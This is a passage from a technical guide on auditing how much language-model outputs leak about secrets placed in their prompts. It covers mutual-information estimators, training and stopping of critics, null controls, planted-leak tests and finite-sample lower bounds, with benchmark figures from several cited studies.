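The auditor should split the data first and shuffle within each part, so that no held-out target appears in training. Reshuffling at every training step gives the critic more varied shuffled pairs without requiring more data. True and shuffled pairs must also go through the same code. If the shuffling script adds a space after each target, the critic can use the space to tell the pairs apart, and the estimated leakage can be far too high.

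Putting several responses to the same secret in one batch lowers the maximum InfoNCE estimate. If a batch of 30 pairs contains ten responses to each of three secrets, every output has ten identical correct candidates among its 30, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, however long the secrets are. Taking one response per drawn secret avoids this.

### When to stop training

Abdelaleem and colleagues tracked a critic's score during training on 256 pairs and on 16,384 pairs, where the true value was 4 bits. The score on the training pairs rose past the true value, with no visible change in the curve at that point. The score on separate test pairs rose, then fell as the critic began to memorise the training pairs. They therefore keep the critic from the epoch (one pass through the training data) with the highest test score.

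They then report that critic's score on the training pairs, because the test scores came out too low in their experiments. This may give a better estimate, but it isn't a guaranteed lower bound, since the critic is scored on the same pairs it was fitted to. Their justification assumes that the trained critic is close to the ideal one. They report that the full procedure never significantly overestimated the true value in their experiments, but this is reassuring only for similar data.

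The peak is slightly too high on average because it is the best score from many epochs. An auditor who needs a lower bound should therefore use it only to choose the critic, then score that critic on a third set.

Limiting the critic also reduces memorisation. Abdelaleem and colleagues add random noise to the encoders' vectors and penalise vectors that are too precise. When the true value was 8 bits, SMILE, the estimator that clips shuffled scores, badly overestimated it as the sample grew, while the version with noise stayed close. Sreekar and colleagues use their small cosine networks for the same purpose. But a tightly limited critic can miss faint clues, so the auditor should use validation data to choose the strength of the penalty.

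### Reading a learning curve

A low reading has several possible causes, and comparing the scores on training and validation data helps to separate them.

| Cause | Training and validation scores | What raises the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Training high, validation much lower | More secrets |
| Training stopped too early | Both low and still rising | More steps or another learning rate |
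| Critic too weak | Both low and close together | A larger or different critic |
| InfoNCE at its ceiling | Both close to log K | A larger batch or another bound |
| Little leakage | Both low and close together | Nothing |

A learning curve tests the first cause, a shortage of training data. The auditor trains the critic on, say, 100, 200, 400 and 800 secrets and scores each version on the same separate data. If the score is still rising at 800, the shortage is holding it down. Each point on the curve needs several runs with different random starting weights. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that their estimates varied about as much on large samples as on small ones, probably because most of the variation came from the training itself.

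A curve can also level off well below the true value. Foresti and colleagues give an example with Gaussian variables, where the true value is 8 nats. The last column is for MINDE, an estimator based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data.

| Training pairs | InfoNCE | Donsker–Varadhan | NWJ | MINDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.09 | 6.22 | 5.05 | 360.22 |
| 1,000 | 5.80 | 6.71 | 5.71 | 28.90 |
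| 10,000 | 5.94 | 6.76 | 5.72 | 8.12 |
| 100,000 | 5.95 | 6.66 | 5.71 | 7.81 |

As the number of pairs increased from 10,000 to 100,000, the InfoNCE estimate rose by 0.01 nats and was still 2 nats below the true value, mostly because of its ceiling. The Donsker–Varadhan estimate has no such ceiling, but it also levelled off, more than a nat below the true value.

When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the 4 bits over more underlying dimensions, estimates stayed near zero until the sample size passed a threshold, then rose fairly sharply. In their model, the threshold grows with the square of the number of dimensions and shrinks as the information increases. Leakage that consists of many faint clues could therefore produce the same flat curve as no leakage if the samples are too small.

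The last three rows of the earlier table show why a flat curve needs further checks. A larger batch shows whether the estimate is at its ceiling. If several different critics level off at the same value, that is better evidence that the outputs contain little more information about the target, although critics built on the same encoder may miss the same information. The auditor needs data with a known answer to tell a weak critic from a model that leaks little.

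### Null controls

In a null control, the auditor shuffles the targets so that they are unrelated to the outputs, then reruns the whole procedure, including the splitting, training, early stopping, recalibration and choice of critic. With shuffled targets, the true value is zero. A valid lower bound can't average more than the true value, so the readings should average zero or slightly less.

The shuffle should reassign targets by secret, so that all responses to one secret get the same new target. Suppose the auditor has mistakenly put responses to the same secret in both the training and test sets. If those responses resemble each other, the decoder can learn which new target belongs to each secret's group of responses, and the control gives a high reading that reveals the mistake. Shuffling individual responses would break up the groups and hide the mistake.

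Repeating the selection step also shows how much luck adds to the result. Suppose an auditor tries 50 decoders on the same test set and reports the best score. If their scores on unrelated data vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 bits, the best will score about 0.11 bits on average. A null control on a single fixed decoder would not detect this increase.

A reasonable pass criterion is that the average reading over 19 shuffles is no higher than zero, within its sampling error. If outputs and targets were unrelated, the real reading would be higher than all 19 shuffled readings only 1 time in 20, so that result is evidence that the outputs leak something about the target. It doesn't establish how many bits they leak.

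A dummy target can expose shortcuts that shuffling misses, such as a link between the secret and the order of the samples. While collecting the outputs, the auditor draws a second random number for each sample and stores it the same way as the real secret, but never puts it in the prompt. If the reading for the dummy is clearly above zero, it must come from the bookkeeping.

An estimator can pass a null control without being able to detect a nonzero value. In Foresti and colleagues' tests on vectors of 16 numbers computed from images, a nearest-neighbour estimator called WKL had no error when the true value was zero. For every other true value, its error equalled the true value, as it would if WKL always returned zero. One version of MINDE had the opposite problem, giving an estimate of 4.06 nats on the same data when the true value was zero.

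### Planted leaks

The auditor plants leaks to test whether the procedure finds information that the outputs contain. They start with outputs from a model that had no secret in its prompt, so the original text leaks nothing. They then assign each output a random digit as its target and edit the text to reveal that digit with a known amount of noise.

A noisy channel that Foresti and colleagues use in their benchmark makes the amount easy to set. It replaces a share ε of the digits with new random ones and passes on the rest. For a target with K equally likely values, the information that gets through is

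$$I = \log_2 K + s\log_2 s + (1-s)\log_2\frac{\varepsilon}{K}, \qquad s = 1-\varepsilon\Big(1-\frac1K\Big),$$

where s is the probability that the digit comes out unchanged. For a decimal digit, K is 10, and the formula gives the following values.

| Share of digits replaced | Planted leak (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.32 |
| 20% | 2.07 |
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 |

The noisy digit might set the number of items in a list, the choice among ten opening sentences, or the theme of a story. If a reader can always recover the noisy digit from the edited text, the text leaks exactly the amount in the table. This is easy to arrange for a list but harder for a theme, because a model asked to write a nautical story may not make it recognisably nautical. When the digit can't always be recovered, the table gives only the maximum the text can leak, and a low reading may be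 due to the edit rather than the critic.

The auditor should set the pass criteria in advance. For example, the procedure might have to recover at least 80% of every leak of 0.18 bits or more, rank the leaks in the right order, and never exceed the planted amount by more than sampling error. The smallest leak the procedure reliably finds is its detection limit for that kind of clue. With 100 held-out secrets, this limit can't be very low, because even a perfect decoder's estimate of the 0.05-bit leak would have a standard deviation of 0.04 bits.

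Rare disclosures are worth testing separately. If a model states the digit openly in 1 answer out of 20 and otherwise reveals nothing, it leaks about 0.17 bits, but a training set of 800 answers would contain only about 40 disclosures to learn from. Foresti and colleagues built a similar case, in which one uninformative value occurs most of the time and the other values carry a lot of information. When the true mutual information was 5 nats, the InfoNCE error was 1.92 nats, compared with 0.30 for Gaussian variables.

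### Three consistency checks

Song and Ermon proposed three checks that an auditor can run on real data without knowing the true leakage. The estimate should be zero when the variables are independent. Processing the data should not raise the estimate, and adding a processed copy to the original data should not change it. Finally, the estimate should double for two independent copies of the problem.

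"Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators" tested the checks on handwritten digits and colour photographs. One variable was an image and the other was the top few rows of the same image. The paper compared InfoNCE, MINE (the neural version of Donsker–Varadhan), SMILE, and a generative method that fits one model to the pairs and one to each variable alone.

| Check | What they compared | What failed |
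|---|---|---|
| Independence | An image and no rows of it | Generative method |
| Processing | Adding a second copy of the image and a shorter strip from it | MINE on digits, generative method on photographs |
| Additivity | Two independent images and their top rows | InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE, except with very few rows |

In the additivity check, the ratio should have been 2. As the strips grew, it fell towards 1 for all three critic-based methods, so two images appeared to share no more information with their strips than one did. Song and Ermon suggest that the starting weights and saturation of the training objective might have caused this. For InfoNCE, the log K ceiling would have this effect, because an estimate already at the ceiling can't double.

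The checks also apply to text. To test additivity, the auditor joins two unrelated outputs into one text and their two secrets into one target, then trains a new critic. The new estimate should be twice the original. If it is well below that, the method would also underestimate a larger leak.

To test data processing, the auditor can delete the second half of every output and train a new critic. If the reading rises, the full-text critic missed information it could have used. The auditor can keep the higher reading as a valid lower bound for the full text, since the full text contains the half, provided that the choice between the two critics used only validation data.

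Song and Ermon designed the checks partly for researchers who want to increase or decrease mutual information. They point out that an estimator that is wrong by a constant factor can still serve that purpose. The factor matters in an audit, but the checks can't detect it. An estimator that always returns half the leakage, or always returns zero, passes all three.

### A benchmark from 0 to 10 nats

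Foresti and colleagues published a benchmark in July 2026 that tests estimators against true values. They started with pairs of variables whose mutual information has an exact formula, then transformed each variable reversibly, which makes estimation harder without changing the mutual information. The true values run from 0 to 10 nats (14.4 bits) in steps of 1 nat, and the variables have one to three dimensions. The researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

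A separate test on one-dimensional variables changed the number of samples and the width of the critic's hidden layer. The table shows the average error in nats across the continuous distributions.

| Estimator | Width | 100 samples | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 16 | 2.70 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| InfoNCE | 128 | 3.16 | 1.82 | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Donsker–Varadhan | 16 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
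| Donsker–Varadhan | 128 | 1.90 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| NWJ | 16 | 2.85 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.67 |
| NWJ | 128 | 2.73 | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.67 |

Foresti and colleagues conclude that network size doesn't seem to affect the estimates, which is roughly true at 10,000 samples but not at 100. With 100 samples, the wider network made the InfoNCE estimate worse by 0.46 nats and the Donsker–Varadhan estimate better by 0.60. Leakage audits often have sample sizes closer to 100 than to 10,000, so an auditor should still compare several network sizes.

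These averages are a poor guide to the error on a small leak, because errors at large true values dominate them. With Gaussian variables and 10,000 samples, the InfoNCE error was at most 0.30 nats for true values up to 5, but 3.89 nats for a true value of 10. True values of 7 and above account for about 90% of the total error. In the benchmark's other tests, InfoNCE never exceeded 6.24 nats, the ceiling for a batch of 512, so more samples could not have removed most of this error.

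But small true values can be hard to estimate. In another test, Foresti and colleagues used a neural network to bend Gaussian data reversibly into circles, crescents or an S-shaped surface. The true value was 1 nat for all four datasets, but the InfoNCE error was 0.02 nats for the plain Gaussian data, 0.07 for circles, 0.20 for crescents and 0.56 for the S shape. Text is also a complicated encoding of whatever it reveals, so an auditor can't assume that a small leak is easy to measure.

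Their main conclusion is that no estimator is best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour methods, which estimate information from the distances between samples, were the most accurate on data with few dimensions and needed the least computing. One of them, KSG, was off by at most 0.01 nats on the image vectors of 16 numbers, but it was too slow for vectors of 512. MINDE was the most accurate for large true values when it had plenty of data. The variational estimators worked well on long vectors but underestimated large true values.

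When the claim is that a model leaks at least a certain amount, MINDE and KSG are better suited to checking a critic's result than to replacing it, because neither offers a guaranteed lower bound.

### Pairs of texts from the same class

Lee and Rhee's 2024 benchmark uses real images and texts. As Foresti and colleagues describe it, the method draws two items from the same randomly chosen class. If the items share nothing except the class, and each item is enough to determine the class, their mutual information equals the entropy of the class. For example, two film reviews that are either both positive or both negative, with equal probability, share 1 bit.

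The method needs both conditions. If some reviews are ambiguous, the two texts share less than 1 bit, and an accurate estimator will appear to underestimate. Foresti and colleagues also object that the test is only as hard as classifying the items. A critic that can tell a positive review from a negative one may still miss a secret that shows only in the choice of imagery. The researchers extend the method to continuous quantities by pairing images according to brightness. When the paired raw images shared 5 nats, the Donsker–Varadhan error was 2.30 nats and the NWJ error was 3.49 nats.

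### A protocol that can report failure

Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the main problem with neural estimators is that nobody can tell when they have failed. Their protocol tests how the estimate depends on the amount of data. They repeatedly split the sample into equal parts, from one part up to ten, train a new critic on each part, and plot the average estimate against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, they extend the line to an unlimited sample and report that value with an error range. If the points curve, they drop the smallest parts and try again, and if no straight section remains, they report failure.

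In the test with 500 dimensions on each side, the protocol came close to the true 4 bits with only 256 pairs. On pairs of distorted images of the same handwritten digit, which share at most 3.32 bits, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs. A slight bend in the line suggested that samples below about 4,000 pairs would make the estimates too low. On a standard problem with 50-dimensional Gaussian variables and a true value of 1.62 nats, the protocol gave 1.60 ± 0.03, compared with 1.40 for ordinary InfoNCE.

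These results depend on the two variables being linked through a few underlying dimensions. With the same 4 bits spread over 100 dimensions, the critic recovered only part of the information, even from about 100,000 pairs. With 500 dimensions, each carrying 0.008 bits, the estimate remained far below the true value. Abdelaleem and colleagues say that the curve correctly signals failure when there are too many dimensions. They also warn that if the critic is too limited, the line can be straight and the answer still wrong, because the critic can miss the same information at every sample size.

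For an audit, the protocol is more useful as a warning than as a source of lower bounds, because the value it reports is extrapolated from training scores and can exceed the true leakage. The smallest parts of the sample also become very small. If an auditor has 800 secrets, a tenth is only 80.

### Applying the results to language-model outputs

The mathematical limits still hold for text, so InfoNCE has the same ceiling and a valid lower bound remains valid. But the error sizes from the benchmarks don't carry over, because the benchmarks mostly use small critics trained from scratch on numbers or images, while an audit would use a pretrained language model on text, with far fewer samples than the larger tests.

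Whether a leak resembles the easy or the hard cases depends on the target. A yes/no flag may affect the text in only a few ways, which would make the leak easier for a critic to measure. A long note can leave many faint traces, each linked to a different detail, which would be more like the tests with hundreds of dimensions. An auditor can plant leaks to measure the critic's error on their own kind of output, but only for the clues they thought to plant. For example, a critic that detects a leak through the length of a list might still miss one through a spiral staircase in a story about a lighthouse.

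An open model allows a more natural test. The auditor puts one of 100 two-digit secrets in the prompt and samples an answer. The auditor then runs the model again to compute the exact probability of that answer with each of the 100 secrets in the prompt. These probabilities give the probability of every secret given the answer, which is what a perfect decoder would output. Averaging the log loss over many answers gives the true leakage of the answer text, apart from sampling error. The calculation has to use the same sampling settings that generated the answers.

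The auditor can then train a critic on the same answers and see how much of the leakage it recovers. This test uses clues that a language model produced by itself rather than planted edits. Its result applies to a commercial model only if that model reveals secrets in similar ways.

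## Turning a held-out score into a valid lower bound

The decoder and critic bounds lie below the true leakage when their averages are exact. But an auditor can only average over a sample, and the result can exceed the true leakage by chance or because the calculation is biased upward. To claim that outputs leak at least a certain amount, the auditor needs a high-confidence lower bound, which is a number, computed from samples, that lies below the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%.

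### Scores on training data

A network that has memorised its training pairs scores far too well on them, and no simple correction fixes this afterwards. In *Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator*, Lin, Sur and colleagues (2019) compare how many samples a guarantee requires when the training data is reused and when it is not. Their example is a critic with 10,000 weights and scores between −1 and 1. To be 95% confident that the sample value is within 0.1 nats of the value that unlimited data would give, an auditor needs 18,756,256 samples if the critic was trained on the same data, and 10,742 if it was trained on other data.

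The first guarantee has to hold for every critic that training could have produced, because the samples determined which one it produced. The second has to hold for only one critic, which was fixed before the auditor looked at the held-out data, so it doesn't depend on the critic's number of weights.

The larger figure is probably too low. It comes from a theorem by Belghazi and colleagues. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) corrects an error in the proof, and in the corrected version the bound depends exponentially on the limit on the critic's scores.

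The smaller figure guarantees only that one critic's bound is measured accurately, and that bound may be far below the leakage if the critic is poor. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing the critic is close to the best in its class would take about as much data as before.

### The logarithm of a sample average

Even on held-out data, the estimate of the Donsker–Varadhan bound is too large on average. The bound subtracts the logarithm of the average of e^f over shuffled pairs. Because the logarithm curves downward, underestimating that average lowers the logarithm more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it, so the subtracted term is too small on average.

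Suppose a secret has 100 equally likely values and the output reveals it fully, so the true leakage is 4.605 nats. A good critic scores 4.6 when output and secret match and −5 when they don't. With exact averages, its Donsker–Varadhan value is 4.598 nats, just below the true leakage. But 72% of batches of 32 shuffled pairs contain no accidental match. In those batches the average of e^f is e^−5, and the estimate is 4.6 + 5 = 9.6 nats. Batches with one match give 3.5 nats. The mean estimate over all batches is about 7.9 nats, or 11.4 bits, although the secret has only 6.6 bits of entropy.

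A more confident critic makes this worse. If it scored mismatches at −10, the exact value would hardly change, but a batch without a match would give 14.6 nats. Averaging the estimates from many batches doesn't help either, since each is too high on average. The auditor has to pool the shuffled pairs before taking the logarithm. Once their number n is large, the excess is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{shuf}}(r)}{2n} \text{ nats},$$

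where r is the density ratio. For the 100-value secret and 1,000 shuffled pairs, this is 0.05 nats. In the one-bit example, 32 pairs are enough to bring it down to 0.006, so the bias matters mainly when a lot leaks.

This explains how two seemingly conflicting descriptions of MINE, the neural version of Donsker–Varadhan, can both be right. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) describes it as a provable lower bound in the limit of large samples, while Poole and colleagues say its estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds. For the 100-value secret, 32 pairs are far from that limit.

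The NWJ bound avoids this bias because it contains no logarithm of an average. But even with a perfect critic, its estimates for the same secret were too high in nearly three quarters of batches, so the auditor also has to subtract a margin for sampling error.

### The best of several estimates

An auditor who computes several estimates and reports the largest tends to pick one that is too high by chance. For three independent, unbiased estimates of the same quantity, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, the largest is 0.085 bits too high on average. With ten, the excess is 0.154 bits. The excess is smaller if the estimates share samples and so rise and fall together, or if one method is clearly better than the rest.

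Taking the largest of several lower bounds is justified when the bounds are exact, because the largest is also a valid lower bound and the tightest of them. Kaneko and Baldwin give this reason for taking the largest of three estimates, but the argument fails when each bound carries sampling error.

Separate validation and held-out sets prevent this if the auditor makes every choice on the validation set and uses the held-out set only once. These choices include the estimator and the random seed, and also the prompt if the auditor tries several in order to report the leakiest. An auditor who dislikes the final score, changes the decoder and scores it on the same held-out data is using that data as a second validation set.

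### A 95% bound for a decoder

A decoder's log loss is an ordinary average, so a margin for sampling error is easy to calculate once the loss has a maximum. Without one, a single secret to which the decoder gave almost no probability could outweigh all the other samples. The auditor sets the maximum by mixing the decoder's probabilities with a small uniform share. For a secret with M possible values and a share of 1%,

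$$q'(t|z) = 0.99\,q(t|z) + \frac{0.01}{M}.$$

With M = 100, every value gets a probability of at least 0.0001, so the loss is at most B = 13.3 bits. Mixing raises the average loss by at most 0.015 bits, and lowers it if the decoder made confident mistakes. The mixture is still a decoder, so H(T) minus its exact log loss is still a lower bound on the leakage.

Hoeffding's inequality then limits the sampling error. For N independent losses between 0 and B, the true average exceeds the sample average by more than the margin below with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

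$$I(Z;T) \ge H(T) - \hat L(q') - B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where L̂ is the average loss on the held-out samples. McAllester and Stratos give the same interval in a two-sided form. At 95% confidence the margin is 0.51 bits for 1,000 samples and 1.6 bits for 100. If the loss on 1,000 two-digit secrets is 1.20 bits, the auditor can report that the outputs leak at least 6.64 − 1.20 − 0.51 = 4.93 bits.

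The uniform share is worth adjusting when there are few samples. Raising it to 10% lowers the maximum loss to 10.0 bits and the margin for 100 samples from 1.63 to 1.22 bits, but adds up to 0.15 bits to the log loss. The auditor must choose the share before opening the held-out data. The one-bit example needs no mixing, because a decoder that always assigns its guess a probability of 0.8 has a loss of either 0.32 or 2.32 bits. The width of this range, 2 bits, replaces B. With 1,000 samples the margin is 0.08 bits, and the bound is 0.20 bits, compared with the true value of 0.278 bits.

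Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every loss is either zero or the maximum. An empirical Bernstein inequality uses the observed spread of the losses instead and gives a much smaller margin when most losses are similar. The table compares the two for a maximum loss of 13.3 bits and a standard deviation of 1 bit.

| Independent samples | Hoeffding margin (bits) | Empirical Bernstein margin (bits) |
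|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.63 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The normal approximation would give a margin of only 0.16 bits for 100 samples, but it assumes that the sample shows the full range of losses. Suppose a decoder does well on 97% of secrets and incurs the maximum loss on the other 3%. Those failures add about 0.4 bits to the true log loss, and a sample of 100 has a 5% chance of containing none of them. The bootstrap has the same problem, because it estimates the spread by repeatedly redrawing from the sample and so can't produce a failure that the sample doesn't contain.

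In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) produce a different kind of interval. They trained a network on 625,000 synthetic distributions to predict a dataset's mutual information and an interval around it. They report that these intervals are well calibrated and more reliable than bootstrap intervals. This evidence applies to data like their synthetic distributions, so an auditor would have to check the coverage again on planted leaks in text.

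The error range in Abdelaleem and colleagues' protocol comes from the scatter between subsamples, so it doesn't account for an error that all the subsamples share. In their test on digit images, the whole range was below the true value, so the bottom of the range would still be a valid lower bound. If a shared error pushed the estimates up, the bottom of the range could be above the true value.

### Counting secrets instead of responses

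N in these formulas is the number of independent samples. If an auditor collects ten responses to each of 100 secrets, the ten losses for one secret tend to be similar, since some secrets are easier to infer than others. Treating all 1,000 losses as independent gives a Hoeffding margin of 0.51 bits, when the justified margin, using N = 100, is 1.63 bits.

The auditor can instead average the losses for each secret and treat the 100 averages as the sample. If the responses to a secret vary a lot, averaging reduces the spread, which narrows an empirical Bernstein interval. A bootstrap should likewise resample whole secrets, keeping all the responses to each one.

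If all the responses come from five prompts, the bound holds only for those five. To make a claim about user requests in general, the auditor needs a random sample of them, and the number of requests in that sample limits the precision.

Fairoze and colleagues' figures for commercial models show how much these corrections can matter. Their best decoder for Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimated lower bound of 4.58 bits on about 100 test secrets. If they had fixed the prompt, the decoder and the number of answers in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would support a lower bound of 2.9 bits at 95% confidence.

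The published figure comes from the best of many configurations, so it needs a larger margin. An auditor who has no fresh data can divide the 5% chance of error among the candidates. With k candidates, this replaces ln(1/δ) in the formula with ln(k/δ). For 100 candidates, the margin grows from 1.63 to 2.59 bits, and the claim for Opus drops to about 2.0 bits. The leak is still well established, but the guaranteed amount is less than half the published figure. For GPT-5.4 nano, whose best floor was 0.02 bits, 100 secrets are far too few to show that anything leaks.

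### The same guarantee for a critic

Lin and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to a form of the NWJ bound, which is the average score f over true pairs minus the average of e^f over shuffled pairs, plus 1. The inequality requires limits on the scores for both averages. The proof also accounts for the reuse of the same outputs and targets across the n² pairs formed from n held-out samples, so the auditor can use all the pairs without overstating the evidence.

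Limits on the scores also limit how large a bound the auditor can report. In the example that takes 10,742 samples, scores lie between −1 and 1, so the bound can't exceed 1.63 nats (2.4 bits) however much leaks. For the fully leaked 100-value secret, scores have to reach 4.6, so e^f can be as large as 100. By Lin and colleagues' formula, measuring that bound to within 0.1 nats takes about 10 million samples. A decoder for the same secret, with a loss of at most 13.3 bits, needs about 16,000 samples for the same two-sided guarantee.

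With InfoNCE, the pairs in a batch share their candidates, so a simple calculation counts each batch as one sample. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 held-out pairs in batches of 32 and limits the critic's scores to a range of 5 nats. There are 31 full batches, each with a value between −7.2 and 5 bits, and the 95% margin is 2.7 bits, more than half of the estimate's 5-bit maximum.

### The ln N limit

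The Donsker–Varadhan example suggests that some of this loss is unavoidable. If 1 in 32 shuffled pairs were a match scoring 4.6, a sample of 32 shuffled pairs would still have a 36% chance of containing no match. An auditor who sees no match therefore can't rule out that rate. At that rate, the average of e^f would be about 100/32, and the bound would be ln 32, or 3.5 nats, instead of 9.6.

McAllester and Stratos prove that a limit of this kind applies to every method. Suppose a procedure takes N samples and returns a number that is at most the true leakage with probability 99%, whatever the distribution of outputs and targets. Then for any actual distribution and N of at least 50, the number it returns is, with probability at least 96%, no more than

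$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

The limit is 20.5 bits for 100 samples, 27.1 bits for 1,000 and 47.1 bits for a million. It hardly matters for a two-digit secret, but it does matter for a doctor's note, which may contain hundreds of bits.

Leakage can't exceed the entropy of the target, so a lower bound on leakage is also a lower bound on entropy. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 outputs with 1,000 different targets. The targets may be equally likely draws from 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, or from a random pool of 50 million of those strings. A sample of 1,000 from the pool contains no repeats 99% of the time, so the auditor can't tell the two cases apart. But the pool has only 25.6 bits of entropy, so a procedure that reported a lower bound of 30 bits on such samples would almost always be wrong if the targets came from the pool. The formal proof uses the same idea, replacing the rare values of the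 target with a limited number of equally likely ones.

McAllester and Stratos also prove a stricter version for KL divergence, with a short proof. Let p be the distribution of true pairs, which the auditor is assumed to know exactly, and let q be the distribution of shuffled pairs, from which the auditor has N samples. Now alter q slightly:

$$\tilde q = \left(1-\frac1N\right)q + \frac1N\,p.$$

q̃ gives every pair at least 1/N of the probability that p gives it, so the divergence D(p‖q̃) is at most ln N. A sample of N draws from q̃ has at least a 1 in 4 chance of containing no draws from p, in which case it looks exactly like a sample from q. A procedure that returned more than ln N on over 4% of samples from q would therefore do so on over 1% of samples from q̃, breaking its 99% guarantee. For 1,000 samples, the limit is 6.9 nats, or 10 bits. McAllester and Stratos call the setting awkward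 because someone who knew the distribution of true pairs could work out the rest, so they base the main theorem on entropy.

### What a known target distribution changes

The theorem applies to procedures that have to work for every distribution of the target. An auditor who plants secrets knows their distribution, so H(T) is known and doesn't have to be estimated from N samples. The only unknown is how much uncertainty about T remains after seeing the outputs, and a decoder's held-out performance gives an upper bound on that.

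Suppose the secret is one of 2²⁰ equally likely values, and a decoder identifies it correctly in 100 of 100 held-out trials. If the decoder's true accuracy were below 97.05%, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%. At 95% confidence, the error rate is therefore at most 2.95%. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty, gives

$$H(T\mid Z) \le h(0.0295) + 0.0295\times 20 = 0.19 + 0.59 = 0.78 \text{ bits},$$

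so the outputs leak at least 19.2 bits. The log loss would give a weaker result here. Mixing in 1% uniform probability sets the maximum loss at 26.6 bits, and with 100 samples the bound could be no higher than 16.7. The auditor should decide between the two calculations on validation data.

For a uniformly random 128-bit key, the same perfect record gives a lower bound of 122 bits at the theorem's 99% confidence level. This is far above the theorem's limit of 20.5 bits for a procedure with 100 samples. It does not contradict the theorem, because the calculation is valid only when the key's distribution is known.

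The claim then depends on how the auditor drew the keys. A generator that starts from a random 32-bit seed can produce only about four billion different keys, so their entropy is at most 32 bits. Outputs that revealed every key would leak at most 32 bits, but the auditor would report 122 bits.

For yes/no targets, VanderKraats and Banerjee's *A Finite-Sample, Distribution-Free, Probabilistic Lower Bound on Mutual Information* also assumes that the experimenter controls the target's distribution. Their simpler method turns each output into a guess, uses Hoeffding's inequality to find the highest plausible error rate for each value of the target, and converts those rates to a lower bound in bits. In the one-bit example, with 500 held-out samples for each value of the flag and 20% errors on both, the error rates could be as high as 26.6%, which gives a bound of 0.16 bits. An exact binomial limit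 on the overall accuracy would give 0.24 bits.

VanderKraats and Banerjee's main method works with any numerical score, such as a decoder's stated probability, instead of reducing the output to a guess. It compares how the score is distributed when the flag is on and when it is off. A standard inequality gives a band around each of the two observed distributions, and the true distributions lie inside these bands with a chosen probability. An algorithm then finds the pair of distributions within the bands that would carry the least information about the flag. They report that this gives tighter bounds than the simpler method. The result doesn't depend on whether the score is calibrated, because the method measures only how well the score separates the two cases. A decoder that is reliably wrong therefore gives as high a bound as one that is reliably right.

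### Estimating both entropies

When the target is long and its distribution unknown, McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee of a lower bound. One network predicts the target without the output and another with it, and the estimate is the difference between their log losses. For the doctor's note, encoding the note with a language model might take 300 bits on its own and 260 bits given the letter, which gives an estimate of 40 bits.

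Each log loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, so the errors work in opposite directions. With q₀ for the first network and q₁ for the second,

$$L(q_0) - L(q_1) = I(Z;T) + D\big(p(t)\,\|\,q_0(t)\big) - \mathbb{E}_z\Big[D\big(p(t|z)\,\|\,q_1(t|z)\big)\Big].$$

A poor second network lowers the estimate, as in the decoder bound, but a poor first network raises it. If a better model could encode the note in 285 bits without the letter, and the second network were perfect, the true leakage would be 25 bits instead of the estimated 40. The auditor can measure both losses with an error that shrinks as 1/√N, even when the entropies are large, but does not know how far each loss lies above its entropy. Restoring the guarantee would require a lower bound on H(T), and the theorem limits such bounds to the order of ln N.

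In McAllester and Stratos's test on two sets of 128 correlated Gaussian variables, the method did much better than the lower bounds. They trained every method for 3,000 steps, with 128 fresh samples per step. The figures are in nats.

| Method | True value 4.13 | 18.41 | 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker–Varadhan | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
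| Interpolated | 2.77 | 8.18 | 10.45 |
| Difference of entropies, Gaussian model | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |
| Difference of entropies, logistic model | 4.13 | 18.42 | 104.16 |

The researchers tuned each method to come as close as possible to the known answer, so the conditions favoured all of them. They report that the Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ runs were highly unstable, so the figures in those rows are not typical. The difference of entropies also had an advantage because its networks only had to fit simple bell-shaped distributions. A logistic model, which has the wrong shape, did about as well as the correct one, but neither case resembles modelling text.

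On real text, the estimates were 120.3 bits for pairs of related news articles and 54.7 bits for English sentences with their German translations. The true values are unknown. For shuffled pairs, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits, close to the correct value of zero. These controls show that the two networks predict text about equally well when the other text is irrelevant, but their errors may not cancel for real pairs, where the second network has a different task.

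Foresti and colleagues describe the bias of such estimates as significant, because networks that model the separate distributions are generally inconsistent with one another. Using a single network for both predictions reduces the bias, but they note that this has no formal guarantee either.

An auditor can still report the method's estimate alongside a bound. For the doctor's note, the auditor might report a few bits from a critic as the guaranteed minimum and 40 bits as an estimate that could be too high or too low. If the two are far apart, the critic may be at its ceiling or have missed much of the information, or the first network may be a poor model of doctors' notes. Training a better first network directly tests the last possibility, because any reduction in its held-out loss lowers the estimate by the same amount.

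## What can support a claim that little leaks

Developers usually want to claim that their model leaks very little, but a lower bound near zero is weak evidence for that. Even an excellent decoder can miss the whole leak, because text can carry information that no practical decoder can extract. Better evidence comes from computing the exact probability of each output under each possible secret, or from a system design that limits what can leak.

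### Information that readers cannot extract

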